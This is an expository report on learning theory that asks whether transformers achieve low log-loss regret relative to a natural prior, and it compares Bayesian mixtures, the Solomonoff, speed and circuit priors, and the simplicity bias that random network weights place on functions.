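# Whether transformers have low regret relative to a natural prior, and how fast they converge

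## Prediction, priors and regret

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, is trained to assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Statistics has an older model of prediction, the Bayesian learner, which starts with a collection of hypotheses and gives each one a weight before seeing any data. These starting weights are called the prior. As data come in, the learner shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict them well. Theorists can prove how much such a learner loses by not knowing the right hypothesis in advance. They don't yet know whether transformers predict nearly as well as some Bayesian learner with a simple prior, or how much data transformers need to get there. They have answered these questions only for a few much simpler networks.

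### Log loss and regret

In sequential prediction, a forecaster sees outcomes one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every possible next outcome. Information theorists call this problem sequential probability assignment, and *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025) treats next-token prediction by language models as its recent form. The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The loss is one bit if the forecaster gave the outcome probability 1/2, three bits if it gave probability 1/8, and infinite if it gave probability 0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

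Log loss adds up conveniently. Multiplying the probabilities that a forecaster ν gave at each step yields the probability ν(x) that it gave to the whole sequence x, so the total log loss is simply

L(ν, x) = −log ν(x).

The total log loss can also be read as a code length. Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that for every probability distribution ν there is a code that uses −log ν(x) bits to encode x, rounded up to a whole number. Predicting a file well is therefore equivalent to compressing it well. The tutorial also explains why log loss is a trustworthy score. If the data come from a distribution P, no other distribution has a lower expected log loss than P.

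Total log loss alone is a poor measure of how well a forecaster has learned, because some data are unpredictable. On fair coin flips, for example, no forecaster can have an expected loss below one bit per flip. Regret corrects for this by subtracting a comparison predictor's total log loss on the same sequence from the forecaster's. If the forecaster's total is 1,000 bits over a thousand outcomes and the comparison predictor's is 940, the regret is 60 bits. Excess loss is this gap per outcome, which averages 0.06 bits here.

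Regret has to be measured against a restricted set of predictors, because no learner has low regret against all of them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the standard construction for sequences of zeros and ones. For any learner, each symbol in the sequence is the one to which the learner assigned lower probability, or either symbol if the probabilities were equal. The learner therefore assigns probability at most 1/2 to each symbol that occurs, and loses at least one bit per symbol indefinitely. But the sequence is fully determined, so a predictor that has it stored loses nothing. Leike counts wrong guesses rather than bits, but under either measure the regret grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

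In this report, regret always refers to predictions, but the literature also uses the term for decisions. For example, *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies when a model trained to predict an opponent's moves leads to choices with low regret against an adversary.

### The Bayesian mixture

Suppose there is a list of hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, and so on, each of them a complete forecaster in its own right, with prior weights w₁, w₂, … that are positive and sum to at most one. The Bayesian mixture ξ gives each sequence the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it. Its regret against any one of them follows in two lines:

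ξ(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ νⱼ(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

so L(ξ, x) − L(νᵢ, x) = log( νᵢ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ log(1/wᵢ).

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, and the second follows by taking logarithms. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, stress how little this assumes. The data need not be random, and an adversary may choose them. The bound also does not depend on the length of the sequence. With 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of the best hypothesis by more than ten bits, whether it predicts a hundred outcomes or a billion. Its average excess loss after n outcomes is thus at most 10/n bits.

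It may look as though the mixture has to know the whole sequence before it can average over it. It does not. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, write out the step-by-step version, which comes from dividing the mixture's probability for the first t outcomes by its probability for the first t − 1. What remains is an average of the hypotheses' predictions for outcome t, in which hypothesis i has the weight

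wᵢ νᵢ(x₁…xₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ wⱼ νⱼ(x₁…xₜ₋₁).

This is the posterior, the prior updated by Bayes' rule on everything seen so far. The update shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave the past a higher probability.

The guarantee is relative to the hypotheses on the list, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may predict badly too and still have small regret. The bound also gets looser as a hypothesis's prior weight shrinks. Regret relative to a hypothesis with weight 2⁻²⁰ is at most twenty bits, but for a weight of two to the minus one billion the bound is a billion bits, which is useless unless the data set is much larger than that.

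The proof requires only that the learner's probability for the whole sequence is at least wᵢ times the hypothesis's probability. It doesn't use Bayes' rule, so the bound holds for any learner that meets this condition, however it works internally. Leike calls a property of this kind dominance. One predictor dominates another if, on every finite sequence, its probability is at least some fixed positive fraction of the other's. The Bayesian mixture has the required property by construction, but a neural network would have to acquire it some other way.

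### A coin of unknown bias

A coin shows how the bound behaves when the hypotheses form a continuum. Let the hypotheses be all possible biases between 0 and 1, and let the prior be uniform over them. The mixture then follows a rule that goes back to Laplace: after i flips of which k came up heads, it gives heads the probability (k + 1)/(i + 2). For the sequence heads, heads, tails it gives 1/2, then 2/3, then 1/4, which multiply to 1/12, a loss of 3.58 bits. In general, as Bhatt and Kim (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information*, record, a sequence of n flips with k heads gets the probability

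1 / ( (n + 1) · C(n, k) ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k heads among n flips. The coding view makes sense of the formula. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2016) describes a code of exactly this length: spend log(n + 1) bits to state how many heads there were, and then log C(n, k) bits to state which of the possible arrangements occurred.

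The natural comparison is with the bias that fits best in hindsight, k/n. If 70% of the flips come up heads, the totals are as follows.

| Flips | Mixture pays (bits) | Best bias pays (bits) | Regret (bits) | Average excess loss (bits per flip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.37 | 8.81 | 1.55 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 91.26 | 88.13 | 3.13 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 886.07 | 881.29 | 4.78 | 0.0048 |
| 10,000 | 8,819.35 | 8,812.91 | 6.44 | 0.00064 |

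The regret grows like ½ log n, so each tenfold increase in data adds about 1.66 bits, half the base-2 logarithm of ten. The average excess loss falls like (log n)/(2n).

This is more than the constant that the two-line bound would give, and the reason is that no single bias has positive weight under a uniform prior, so that log(1/w) is infinite. The remedy is to count neighbours. A bias within roughly 1/√n of the best one costs only a bit or so extra over all n flips. An interval of that width has a prior weight of order 1/√n, and the logarithm of √n is ½ log n. Feder and colleagues prove the general version for data that come from one of the hypotheses. For any tolerance ε², the expected excess loss is at most

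ε² + (1/n) · log( 1 / w(Θ₀) ),

where Θ₀ is the set of hypotheses whose expected loss per outcome is within ε² of the true one's, and w(Θ₀) is the total prior weight of that set. A wide tolerance makes the first term large, and a narrow one makes the second term large; the best choice balances them. On this view a hypothesis is easy to learn if a large share of the prior lies close to it, however many other hypotheses there are. The idea matters for neural networks, where a great many settings of the weights can compute nearly the same function.

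The choice of prior affects regret even for coin flips. If all n flips come up tails, the uniform prior gives the sequence a probability of 1/(n + 1), while the best bias gives it a probability of 1. The regret is then log(n + 1), which is almost ten bits after a thousand flips, about twice the figure in the table. Bhatt and Kim describe the Krichevsky–Trofimov prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its prediction rule adds one half to each count, where Laplace's adds one. Its regret on a thousand tails is only 5.8 bits. Asymptotically, its worst-case expected regret is ½ log n, the lowest any predictor can achieve for coins, while the uniform prior guarantees only log n.

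The average excess loss over the first n flips differs from the excess loss on the nth flip alone. If the total grows like ½ log n, the average shrinks like (log n)/(2n), while the excess loss on the nth flip is only on the order of 1/n. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) quotes a single-observation bound for the Laplace rule. After T observations, the rule's expected excess loss on a new one is at most (d − 1)/T when there are d possible outcomes, which is 1/T for a coin.

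### Transformers and gradient descent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the attention part of each layer, each position in the text collects information from earlier positions, in proportions that depend on what those positions contain. In the feedforward part, a small network transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside these operations, and large models have billions of them. They are unrelated to the prior weights of a Bayesian learner. With its weights fixed, a transformer is a forecaster in the sense above, because it gives a probability to each possible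 next token and hence to any whole text.

Training starts with random weights. At each step, the training program computes the model's log loss on a batch of text, calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. This is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent when each step uses a fresh random batch. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, puts the scale of training at millions of steps, over billions of weights and trillions of tokens.

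A Bayesian mixture keeps every hypothesis and updates their relative probabilities, whereas gradient descent carries a single setting of the network's weights from step to step and keeps no alternatives. The procedure doesn't specify a prior, and nothing guarantees that the resulting predictions dominate those of any given hypothesis. Whether transformers have low regret therefore has to be discovered by studying them.

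### The question and its two readings

Let R(n) be the regret of the learner A against ξ, the Bayesian mixture for some natural prior, after n examples. We call a prior natural if we can state it briefly without reference to the trained network and it gives useful bounds on real data. The question is whether R(n) is small and how it grows with n.

The question is only meaningful if the prior is natural, because any learner has zero regret relative to a prior that puts all its weight on that learner's own predictions.

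The rate of convergence depends on how fast R(n) grows relative to n. If R(n) stays bounded, the average excess loss falls like 1/n. If R(n) grows like √n, the average excess loss falls like 1/√n, and if R(n) grows in proportion to n, the average excess loss does not approach zero. An excess loss of 1/n bits drops to a thousandth of a bit after a thousand examples, while an excess loss of 1/√n bits takes a million examples to drop that far.

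The question has two readings, which differ in what they treat as the learner. Under the training reading, the learner is the whole training process. It predicts each new batch of text with its current weights before updating them. Its total log loss is the sum of the losses on these predictions, and n is the amount of training data. The hypotheses are functions that a network might learn, and the obvious source of a prior is the architecture together with the random initial weights.

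Under the context reading, the learner is a trained model with fixed weights reading one text, and n counts the tokens or examples in its context. The model can still improve as it reads, which is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* gives the prompt "up -> down, low -> high, small ->". A trained model will probably continue with "big", because the two examples show that the task is to name opposites. The hypotheses are the possible tasks or sources behind the text, and the prior comes largely from how often each occurred in the training data. If a model was trained on flips from many coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its best strategy for a new coin is to follow Laplace's rule.

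The two readings can have different answers. A network might need an enormous number of coin sequences to train, which would mean high regret for the training process, but the trained network might then predict each new coin almost perfectly.

### Why the answer matters

The main attraction is that guarantees would transfer. For any hypothesis i, the learner's regret splits into its regret against the mixture and the mixture's regret against the hypothesis, so that

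L(A, x) − L(νᵢ, x) ≤ R(n) + log(1/wᵢ).

A bound on R(n) would thus turn every theorem of this form about the ideal learner into a theorem about the real one, weakened by R(n). Bushnaq (2025) has a related motive in *From SLT to AIT*, which is to bound the prediction error of exact Bayesian learning on neural networks even when the new inputs differ in kind from the training data.

Researchers in AI safety want such guarantees because proofs about ideal learners currently establish nothing certain about the systems that companies build. The best-known ideal learner uses the Solomonoff prior, which weights every computer program by two to the power of minus its length, and no computer can carry out its calculations. One of AISI's open problems is therefore to find a computable, "Occam-style" prior, one that favours simple hypotheses, so that alignment proofs could apply to real systems. AISI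 wants both the best plan and the regret to be computable in time polynomial in the length of the description. The problem is to design a prior with good properties, so it would stand even if transformers turned out to follow no such prior. It also covers agents that plan as well as predict.

Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that an agent that acts may take a step it cannot undo. If one action leads permanently to a good state and another permanently to a bad one, and two hypotheses disagree about which is which, no agent can have low regret under both. A forecaster whose predictions do not affect the data faces no such trap, which is why the log(1/w) bound needs so few assumptions. Kosoy also notes that for some priors used in planning, known polynomial-time methods approach the Bayesian optimum, but these priors usually do not favor simple hypotheses, and they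 are too limited to express a sophisticated model of the world.

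## Which priors count as natural

Requiring a prior to be simple does not rule out one that copies the learner's own predictions, because simplicity depends on the choice of language. Every probability distribution corresponds to a code, so, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, every prior favors whatever is short in some code. A useful definition of "natural" has to exclude both priors built around the answer and priors that spread probability so evenly that a learner starting from them learns nothing.

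### A prior with no preferences

The most even-handed prior gives every function equal weight. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, which makes kⁿ functions. After the learner has seen the outputs at m inputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still fit. At any unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions take each of the k values. Each value therefore has posterior probability 1/k, the same as before the learner saw any data. This is a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorem.

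Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate it with the numbers 0 to 18 and arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x and answer 0. But the function

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

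fits equally well, because the added product is zero at all three inputs, and f₂(0) is 9.

The failure also shows up in the regret bound. Each of the 19¹⁹ functions has prior weight w = 19⁻¹⁹, so the bound log(1/w) is 80.7 bits. The mixture loses log 19, or 4.25 bits, on each of the 19 inputs, for the same total of 80.7 bits. The bound is correct for every function, but it guarantees no better performance than guessing.

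A smaller class of functions helps only if it contains the true function. There are 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀, so a uniform prior over them has a regret of at most 8.5 bits against f₁, and two examples are enough to identify the function. There are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, a class that contains f₂ but not f₁. If the truth is f₁, a learner with the cubic class settles on f₂ after two examples, sees a third that agrees with f₂, and then gives the fourth outcome a probability of zero. The two classes are the same size, so counting functions gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A general preference for low-degree polynomials doesn't solve the problem, because it fails badly on the function that is 0 for inputs below ten and 10 for the rest, which most people would also call simple.

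Some preference must exist before the data. The past success of straight lines cannot supply it, because the same counting argument applies to whole problems. Even if each past problem revealed a whole function, all kⁿ functions would remain equally possible for the next problem. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the point to evolution with a toy population in which each creature computes one fixed function and dies at its first wrong answer. If the initial population is uniform over all functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

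### Putnam's diagonal argument

A more ambitious prior gives positive weight to every predictor that a computer could run. There are only countably many programs, so suitable weights exist, and the mixture's regret against each predictor would stay below a constant. But Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable learner can achieve this. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument, using the kind of sequence described earlier, in which the learner never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2 and so loses at least one bit per symbol.

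1. Suppose the learner is computable, so that a program can work out its probability for the next symbol after any past.
2. A program can then also produce the sequence, by running the learner at each step and appending the less probable symbol.
3. A predictor that runs this program and gives each resulting symbol a probability of 1 is therefore computable, and it loses nothing.
4. The learner's regret against this computable predictor is at least n bits after n symbols.

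This procedure produces heads, tails, heads, tails and so on when it is run against Laplace's rule for coins with ties going to heads. After 100 flips, the rule's total loss is 103 bits, while a one-line program that predicts the alternation has no loss.

Adding the successful rival to the mixture doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged mixture is also computable and so has its own diagonal sequence. More computing power doesn't help much either, because the rival needs only about as much time as the learner. A learner therefore can't both be computable and compete with all computable predictors, so every candidate for a natural prior lacks one of these properties.

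### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff's proposal gives up computability. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it fair coin flips as its program. The Solomonoff probability M(x) is the chance that the output begins with x. A particular program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2 to the power of −|p|, so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p that print x,

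where each program counts only as far as the computer has read when it finishes printing x. This is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture of all predictors that programs can specify, and the mixture's regret against a predictor with a program of ℓ bits is at most about ℓ bits. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. The regret bound holds anyway.

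No program can compute M. A program can approximate it by running more candidates for longer, but Sterkenburg notes that although the resulting predictions converge, we can't tell how close they are. To make a prediction, we have to stop at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

The prior also depends on the choice of universal computer. If computer V can run programs written for computer U with an interpreter of c bits, then every program for U becomes a program for V that is at most c bits longer. V's total log loss therefore exceeds U's by at most c bits on any data. Because c does not depend on the data, textbooks often treat the choice as harmless, but its importance depends on how much data there is. A million-bit interpreter adds a millionth of a bit per token to the bound over a trillion tokens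 of training data, but a thousand bits per token over a context of a thousand tokens, where the bound is worthless. Sterkenburg points out that, for a fixed sequence, the ratio between the probabilities under two universal computers "can be literally anything".

Several people have looked for a universal machine that would count as the natural one. Leike describes a 2010 attempt by Müller, who imagined universal machines simulating one another with probabilities set by the lengths of their compilers. A stationary distribution of this process would have given each machine a weight, but none exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines with a short compiler on some reference machine, but the choice of reference machine is then arbitrary.

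Putnam's argument also applies to transformers. Transformer training with a fixed random seed is a computable learner, so it has a diagonal sequence on which it loses at least n bits. The Solomonoff mixture loses only a constant ℓ on the same sequence, because a program of about ℓ bits prints it. The transformer's regret relative to the Solomonoff prior is therefore at least n − ℓ. So no way of training a transformer can achieve low regret relative to this prior on all sequences, and any claim of low regret has to be about particular data, such as human writing.

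### Speed priors

Programs that run for a very long time contribute to M as much as fast ones of the same length. Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 to discount them, and called the result the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it together with a variant of their own,

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x,

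where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. A program now costs its length plus the logarithm of its running time, so that doubling the running time costs one bit. A program of 1,000 bits that takes n² steps to print n symbols costs 1,000 + 2 log n bits, which is about 1,040 bits for a million symbols. More generally, Filan and colleagues prove that if the data come from a source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the expected regret of S against that source grows no faster than log n.

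Schmidhuber's original prior weights each program by roughly 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x). A program that prints random data has to contain the random bits, and the doubled length penalizes those bits twice, so the same proof gives a regret bound that includes the entropy of the data. For coin flips, the entropy is one bit per flip, which makes the bound useless. Filan and colleagues prove that the original prior makes only about log n errors on sequences that a program prints deterministically in polynomial time, but they leave the random case open.

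Both priors are computable, but the paper's algorithms take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Neither has a polynomial-time algorithm, and the proof is Putnam's argument with a time bound. A program that closely approximated the prior in polynomial time could also produce the diagonal sequence in polynomial time. The prior would then have to predict that sequence with few errors, but the sequence is constructed to force an error at every step. Similarly, the computation needed to train a network of fixed size grows in proportion to the data, so the network's diagonal sequence is easy to compute, and the network's regret relative to S on that sequence is at least n minus a multiple of log n.

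Fixing limits on running time and program length in advance avoids the problem. Vovk showed in 1989 how to predict well in polynomial time on all sources that run within a given polynomial time limit and have programs of only about log n bits. This is possible because there are only about nᶜ programs of c · log n bits. However, the predictor may fail on a source that needs slightly more time than the limit allows. A polynomial-time method can also be impractical, since there are already about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits.

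### The circuit prior

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations without loops, for example AND, OR and NOT gates acting on bits. The circuit prior gives more weight to a function the fewer gates it takes to compute it. One way to make this exact is to write the circuit down. Each gate needs about two bits for its type and log(n + s) bits for each of its two inputs, where n is the number of input bits and s the number of gates. The whole circuit then takes about

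s · (2 + 2 log(n + s)) bits,

and its weight is two to the power of minus that number. With 100 inputs and 1,000 gates the cost is about 22,200 bits. Over a million examples this adds at most 0.022 bits per example to the loss of a Bayesian mixture; over a thousand examples the bound allows 22 bits each, and says nothing.

This prior matches intuition on the functions modulo 19. The function f₁ needs no gates, because its output is its input, whereas f₂ needs several multiplications. The step function that was the counterexample to preferring low-degree polynomials also needs few gates, since it only compares its input with ten.

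Circuit priors and speed priors penalize long computations differently. Under a speed prior, a short program can run a loop a million times with a penalty of only 20 bits for the running time. Unrolled into a circuit, the same computation may take a million gates or more, for a penalty of tens of millions of bits. A transformer is more like a circuit, because with a fixed context length it performs the same number of operations for every prediction. This changes if the model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work showing that recurrence and an external memory turn circuits into universal computers, and that transformers with this kind of chain of thought move in that direction.

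The choice of gates matters more here than the choice of universal computer does for M. Replacing AND and OR gates with NAND gates multiplies the size of a circuit by a small factor, whereas changing the universal computer only adds a constant. A bound of 22,200 bits might become 50,000, for example. This increase is a minor problem when data are plentiful, but it grows with the complexity of the function.

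This prior is worth taking seriously because small feedforward networks can encode small circuits directly, and in some networks random weights provably favor functions with small descriptions of this kind. Each circuit is quick to run, but computing the mixture means summing over an enormous number of them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can match the mixture on every small circuit.

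### Priors with fast optimal behavior

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy starts from the amount of computation required and asks for a "frugal universal prior". It should favor hypotheses with short descriptions and be rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world. For each hypothesis, a program should find a nearly optimal plan in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description. When all actions are reversible, some polynomial-time learner should also have a good regret bound.

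The planning requirement is easy to meet for a forecaster. If the hypothesis is known, the best policy is to report its probabilities, so the hypothesis only has to be quick to evaluate. The requirement for a fast learner is harder, and priors over time-limited programs fail to meet it. Kosoy suspects that time limits work badly because they are unrelated to how a program is built from parts.

The suggested remedy is a more restricted language for hypotheses. A standard model of a changing world lists its states and the probability of moving between them under each action. With 20 objects that can each be in ten states, the world has 10²⁰ states to list. In one of the languages that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes, large models are therefore built from parts that do not interact and processes that run on different time scales. A program can find the optimal plan for such a model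 in time polynomial in the length of the model's description, but regret bounds for learning these models were still to be proved in 2023.

Kosoy also thinks it is plausible that transformers and other deep learning methods already learn under a frugal universal prior. If so, researchers could discover the prior by studying networks. They would still have to define it without referring to the trained network, because otherwise the claim that transformers follow it would be circular.

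### Regret as missing information

The arbitrary choice of computer remains the weak point of the Solomonoff prior. Ebtekar and colleagues make this choice part of the theory. They give the universal computer a second input, q, which holds everything the learner can look up, such as software libraries, reference works and earlier data. They call the computer together with q an information vantage point. The probability M^q(x) is the chance that a random program with access to q prints something that begins with x.

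Information is accessible from a vantage point if a short program can obtain it there. Printing the text of *Hamlet* from scratch takes a long program, but on a computer with an internet connection, a short command can fetch it. A better programming language is not a problem either, because a learner who has it can include its interpreter in q.

Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor μ. Let p be the rival's complete code, including any data stored in it, and define

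I(p : x | q) = log( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ).

This is the number of bits by which access to p shortens the description of the data x, for someone who already has q. The theorem says that, for every x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ, x) ≤ I(p : x | q) + c,

where c depends only on the universal computer. The proof is short. A Solomonoff predictor that can read p can imitate the rival, so M^p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ(x). Access to q in addition to p lowers the probability of x by at most another constant factor, so M^(p,q)(x) is also at least a fixed fraction of μ(x). Dividing by M^q(x) and taking logarithms gives the result.

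The older bound uses the length of the rival's code. If that code contains a billion random bits that the rival uses as coin flips, the older bound allows a regret of a billion bits. The new bound allows almost none, because the random bits have nothing to do with the data. If the rival instead stores the test data in its code, it contains all the information about x, and the new bound allows a regret of that size. A companion theorem limits this advantage by showing that a program of r bits that writes predictors, with or without random numbers, produces on average at most about r bits of information about x that q did not already make accessible.

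For an untrained network, the vantage point q might contain only common computing operations. For a trained model reading its context, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q may include the training data or the trained weights. Including the training data is fair here, but including the weights would defeat the purpose because the prior would then contain the model being tested.

The theorem does not limit computing time, so anything a short program could compute from q, however long that takes, counts as information the learner already has. It therefore shows that no realistic predictor can beat M^q by much, but leaves open how much worse a transformer does.

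### Is there a universal prior?

Sterkenburg doubts that the Solomonoff approach delivers a universal prior. A universal method would have to match every possible prediction method and be a possible method itself. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable method matches every computable method. Solomonoff's theory widens the class to probabilities that a program can approximate from below, and this class contains its own mixture. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and no program can approximate M's ratios from below. If one widens the class again to include these predictions, the diagonal argument applies at that level and every later one.

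The second part of the critique concerns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. M gives more weight to shorter programs, and its advocates often take its low regret to vindicate that preference. Sterkenburg replies that the proof of low regret needs only dominance, which holds if every hypothesis has some positive weight. Feeding universal computers random inputs other than fair coin flips yields the same family of predictors, and a program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone. Since the weights add up to at most one, some hypotheses must get very little, but this doesn't determine which ones.

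Calling a real system an approximation of Solomonoff induction also means little. For any computable method, one can design a universal computer and a limit on running time so that the mixture contains only that method. The claim that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction is empty until someone specifies the computer and bounds the error. Sterkenburg would prefer that researchers identify a network's actual bias and ask what kind of data it suits.

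Ebtekar and colleagues concede that simplicity has no absolute meaning. They favor programs that are short relative to q because these are accessible, meaning that someone could actually come up with them. A program containing next year's sports results would predict them better than M^q, but no one can write that program now, so doing worse than it is not a defect in M^q. They conclude that no accessible predictor will do much better than M^q, without assuming that the world is simple or claiming that M^q will predict well.

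This is a good answer to the questions of which computer to use and why length should matter. It doesn't make the prior computable, since M^q is as uncomputable as M, and the authors set aside the trade-off between computing time and data, which is most of the problem for transformers. Sterkenburg's advice is better on this narrower point, because he recommends looking for a particular, limited prior that fits what networks do.

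### Three tests

A natural prior in this sense has to pass three tests, but it need not be universal. The first test is that we can define the prior without referring to the outcome of training. The definition may refer to the architecture, the distribution of the initial weights and the training data.

The second test is that a program can compute the mixture's predictions, or approximate them with a known error. An approximation that gives the whole sequence at least half the mixture's probability adds at most one bit to the total loss. If even approximation is too slow, a proven upper bound on the mixture's loss can sometimes replace the computation.

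The third test is whether the bounds are tight enough to be useful on real data. For a hypothesis with a code length of B bits under the prior, the bound is B/n bits per token over n tokens. The candidate priors differ greatly in B and in the work they require.

| Prior | Cost of a hypothesis (bits) | Computing the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all functions | n log k for n inputs and k outputs | Trivial, but it never learns |
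| Solomonoff | Program length | Impossible |
| Speed prior S | Program length plus log of running time | Known algorithm takes doubly exponential time |
| Circuit prior | About 2 + 2 log(n + s) for each of s gates | Sum over exponentially many circuits |

With enough data, even a crude prior can pass the third test. Suppose a network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, and every setting of the weights has the same prior probability. Specifying a setting takes 16 billion bits, so exact Bayesian learning with this prior would have a total excess loss of at most 16 billion bits relative to the best setting. Averaged over a trillion tokens of training data, this bound is 0.016 bits per token. Over a context of 10,000 tokens, it is 1.6 million bits per token.

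## The prior that random weights put on functions

A network's architecture and its random starting weights already define a prior, without anyone having to choose a programming language or a set of gates. Take a fixed architecture and a finite list of inputs. Each setting θ of the weights makes the network compute some function f on those inputs. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the parameter-function map. If the initial weights come from a known distribution, usually a Gaussian for each weight, the weight prior of a function is

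P(f) = the probability that randomly drawn weights θ compute f.

When the labels contain no errors, an exact Bayesian learner with this prior discards every weight setting that disagrees with the data and averages the predictions of the rest. Its regret against f is at most log(1/P(f)), so the bound depends on how much probability the prior gives to the functions that describe real data.

### Why simple functions can take up more room

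Many weight settings compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change the function. Neither does doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it, because a ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the network outputs only yes or no, a small change to a weight usually leaves every output the same.

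Spare neurons raise the prior of simple functions most. If a function needs only a few neurons, the weights into the others can take any value, as long as the weights out of them are zero. Consider a network with seven inputs, one hidden layer of 40 neurons, and weights that are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each hidden neuron has seven incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight, and the output has a bias too, which makes 361 weights. To compute a function that needs only three neurons, it is enough to fix the 27 weights of those neurons, the output bias and the 37 outgoing weights of the other neurons. The remaining 296 weights are free, so the function's prior is at least 3⁻⁶⁵, or about 2⁻¹⁰³. There are 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions of seven bits, with an average prior of 2⁻¹²⁸, so this function's prior is at least 30 million times the average. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a general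 theorem of this kind by Buzaglo and others, which shows that functions that much narrower networks can compute occupy disproportionately large regions of the weight space of wide feedforward networks.

Another argument limits the probability of complex functions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. If a short program can describe the architecture and the distribution of the weights, then we can describe any f by giving that program followed by f's code word in the code that corresponds to P, which takes about log(1/P(f)) bits. The shortest program can't be longer than this description, so

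P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c covers the description of the network. This is only a ceiling. The uniform prior also satisfies it, because a function of seven bits never needs much more than 128 bits. Valle-Pérez and colleagues accept that the theory does not prove that any network has a bias, only what form a bias would take. Since no program can compute K(f), they use a computable estimate of it and look for the pattern P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b), with constants a and b that do not depend on f.

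### Boolean functions of seven bits

Yes-or-no functions of seven bits are a convenient test case because each can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, drew random weights 100 million times for a fully connected network with ten layers of 40 neurons. They estimated P(f) as the fraction of draws in which the network computed f. Their measure of complexity was based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which scans the string and adds each new pattern to a dictionary. A string that produces a larger dictionary counts as more complex.

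The estimated probabilities fell exponentially with complexity, and the value of a was close to 1 for networks with moderate initial weights. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability of about 2^(−K), a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. By contrast, a random string of 128 bits almost always has close to the maximum complexity.

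The probabilities also followed a simple ranking. If r is a function's place in the list from most to least probable, then

P(f) ≈ 1 / (128 · ln 2 · r).

This is Zipf's law. If it held exactly, the most probable function would have a probability of 1.1%, and the top million functions would have a total probability of 16%. The regret of the Bayesian mixture against the function at rank r would be at most log₂ r + 6.5 bits. For the millionth function that is 26 bits, compared with 128 bits under a uniform prior.

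A function with a probability below 10⁻⁸ will probably never appear in a hundred million draws, so the experiments measure negative log₂ probabilities up to about 27 bits and extrapolate the rest. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, found a similar ranking for single-layer perceptrons. With only five input bits, they could sample every function the network can express, and the probabilities departed from Zipf's law at the highest ranks.

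### Ordered and chaotic networks

Large initial weights can weaken the bias. In a network with tanh activations, which squash each neuron's output into the range from −1 to 1, small weights make the representations of similar inputs more alike from layer to layer (the ordered regime). Large weights amplify small differences until similar inputs give almost unrelated outputs (the chaotic regime). Weight size has little effect in ReLU networks, because larger weights mostly rescale the output without changing its sign.

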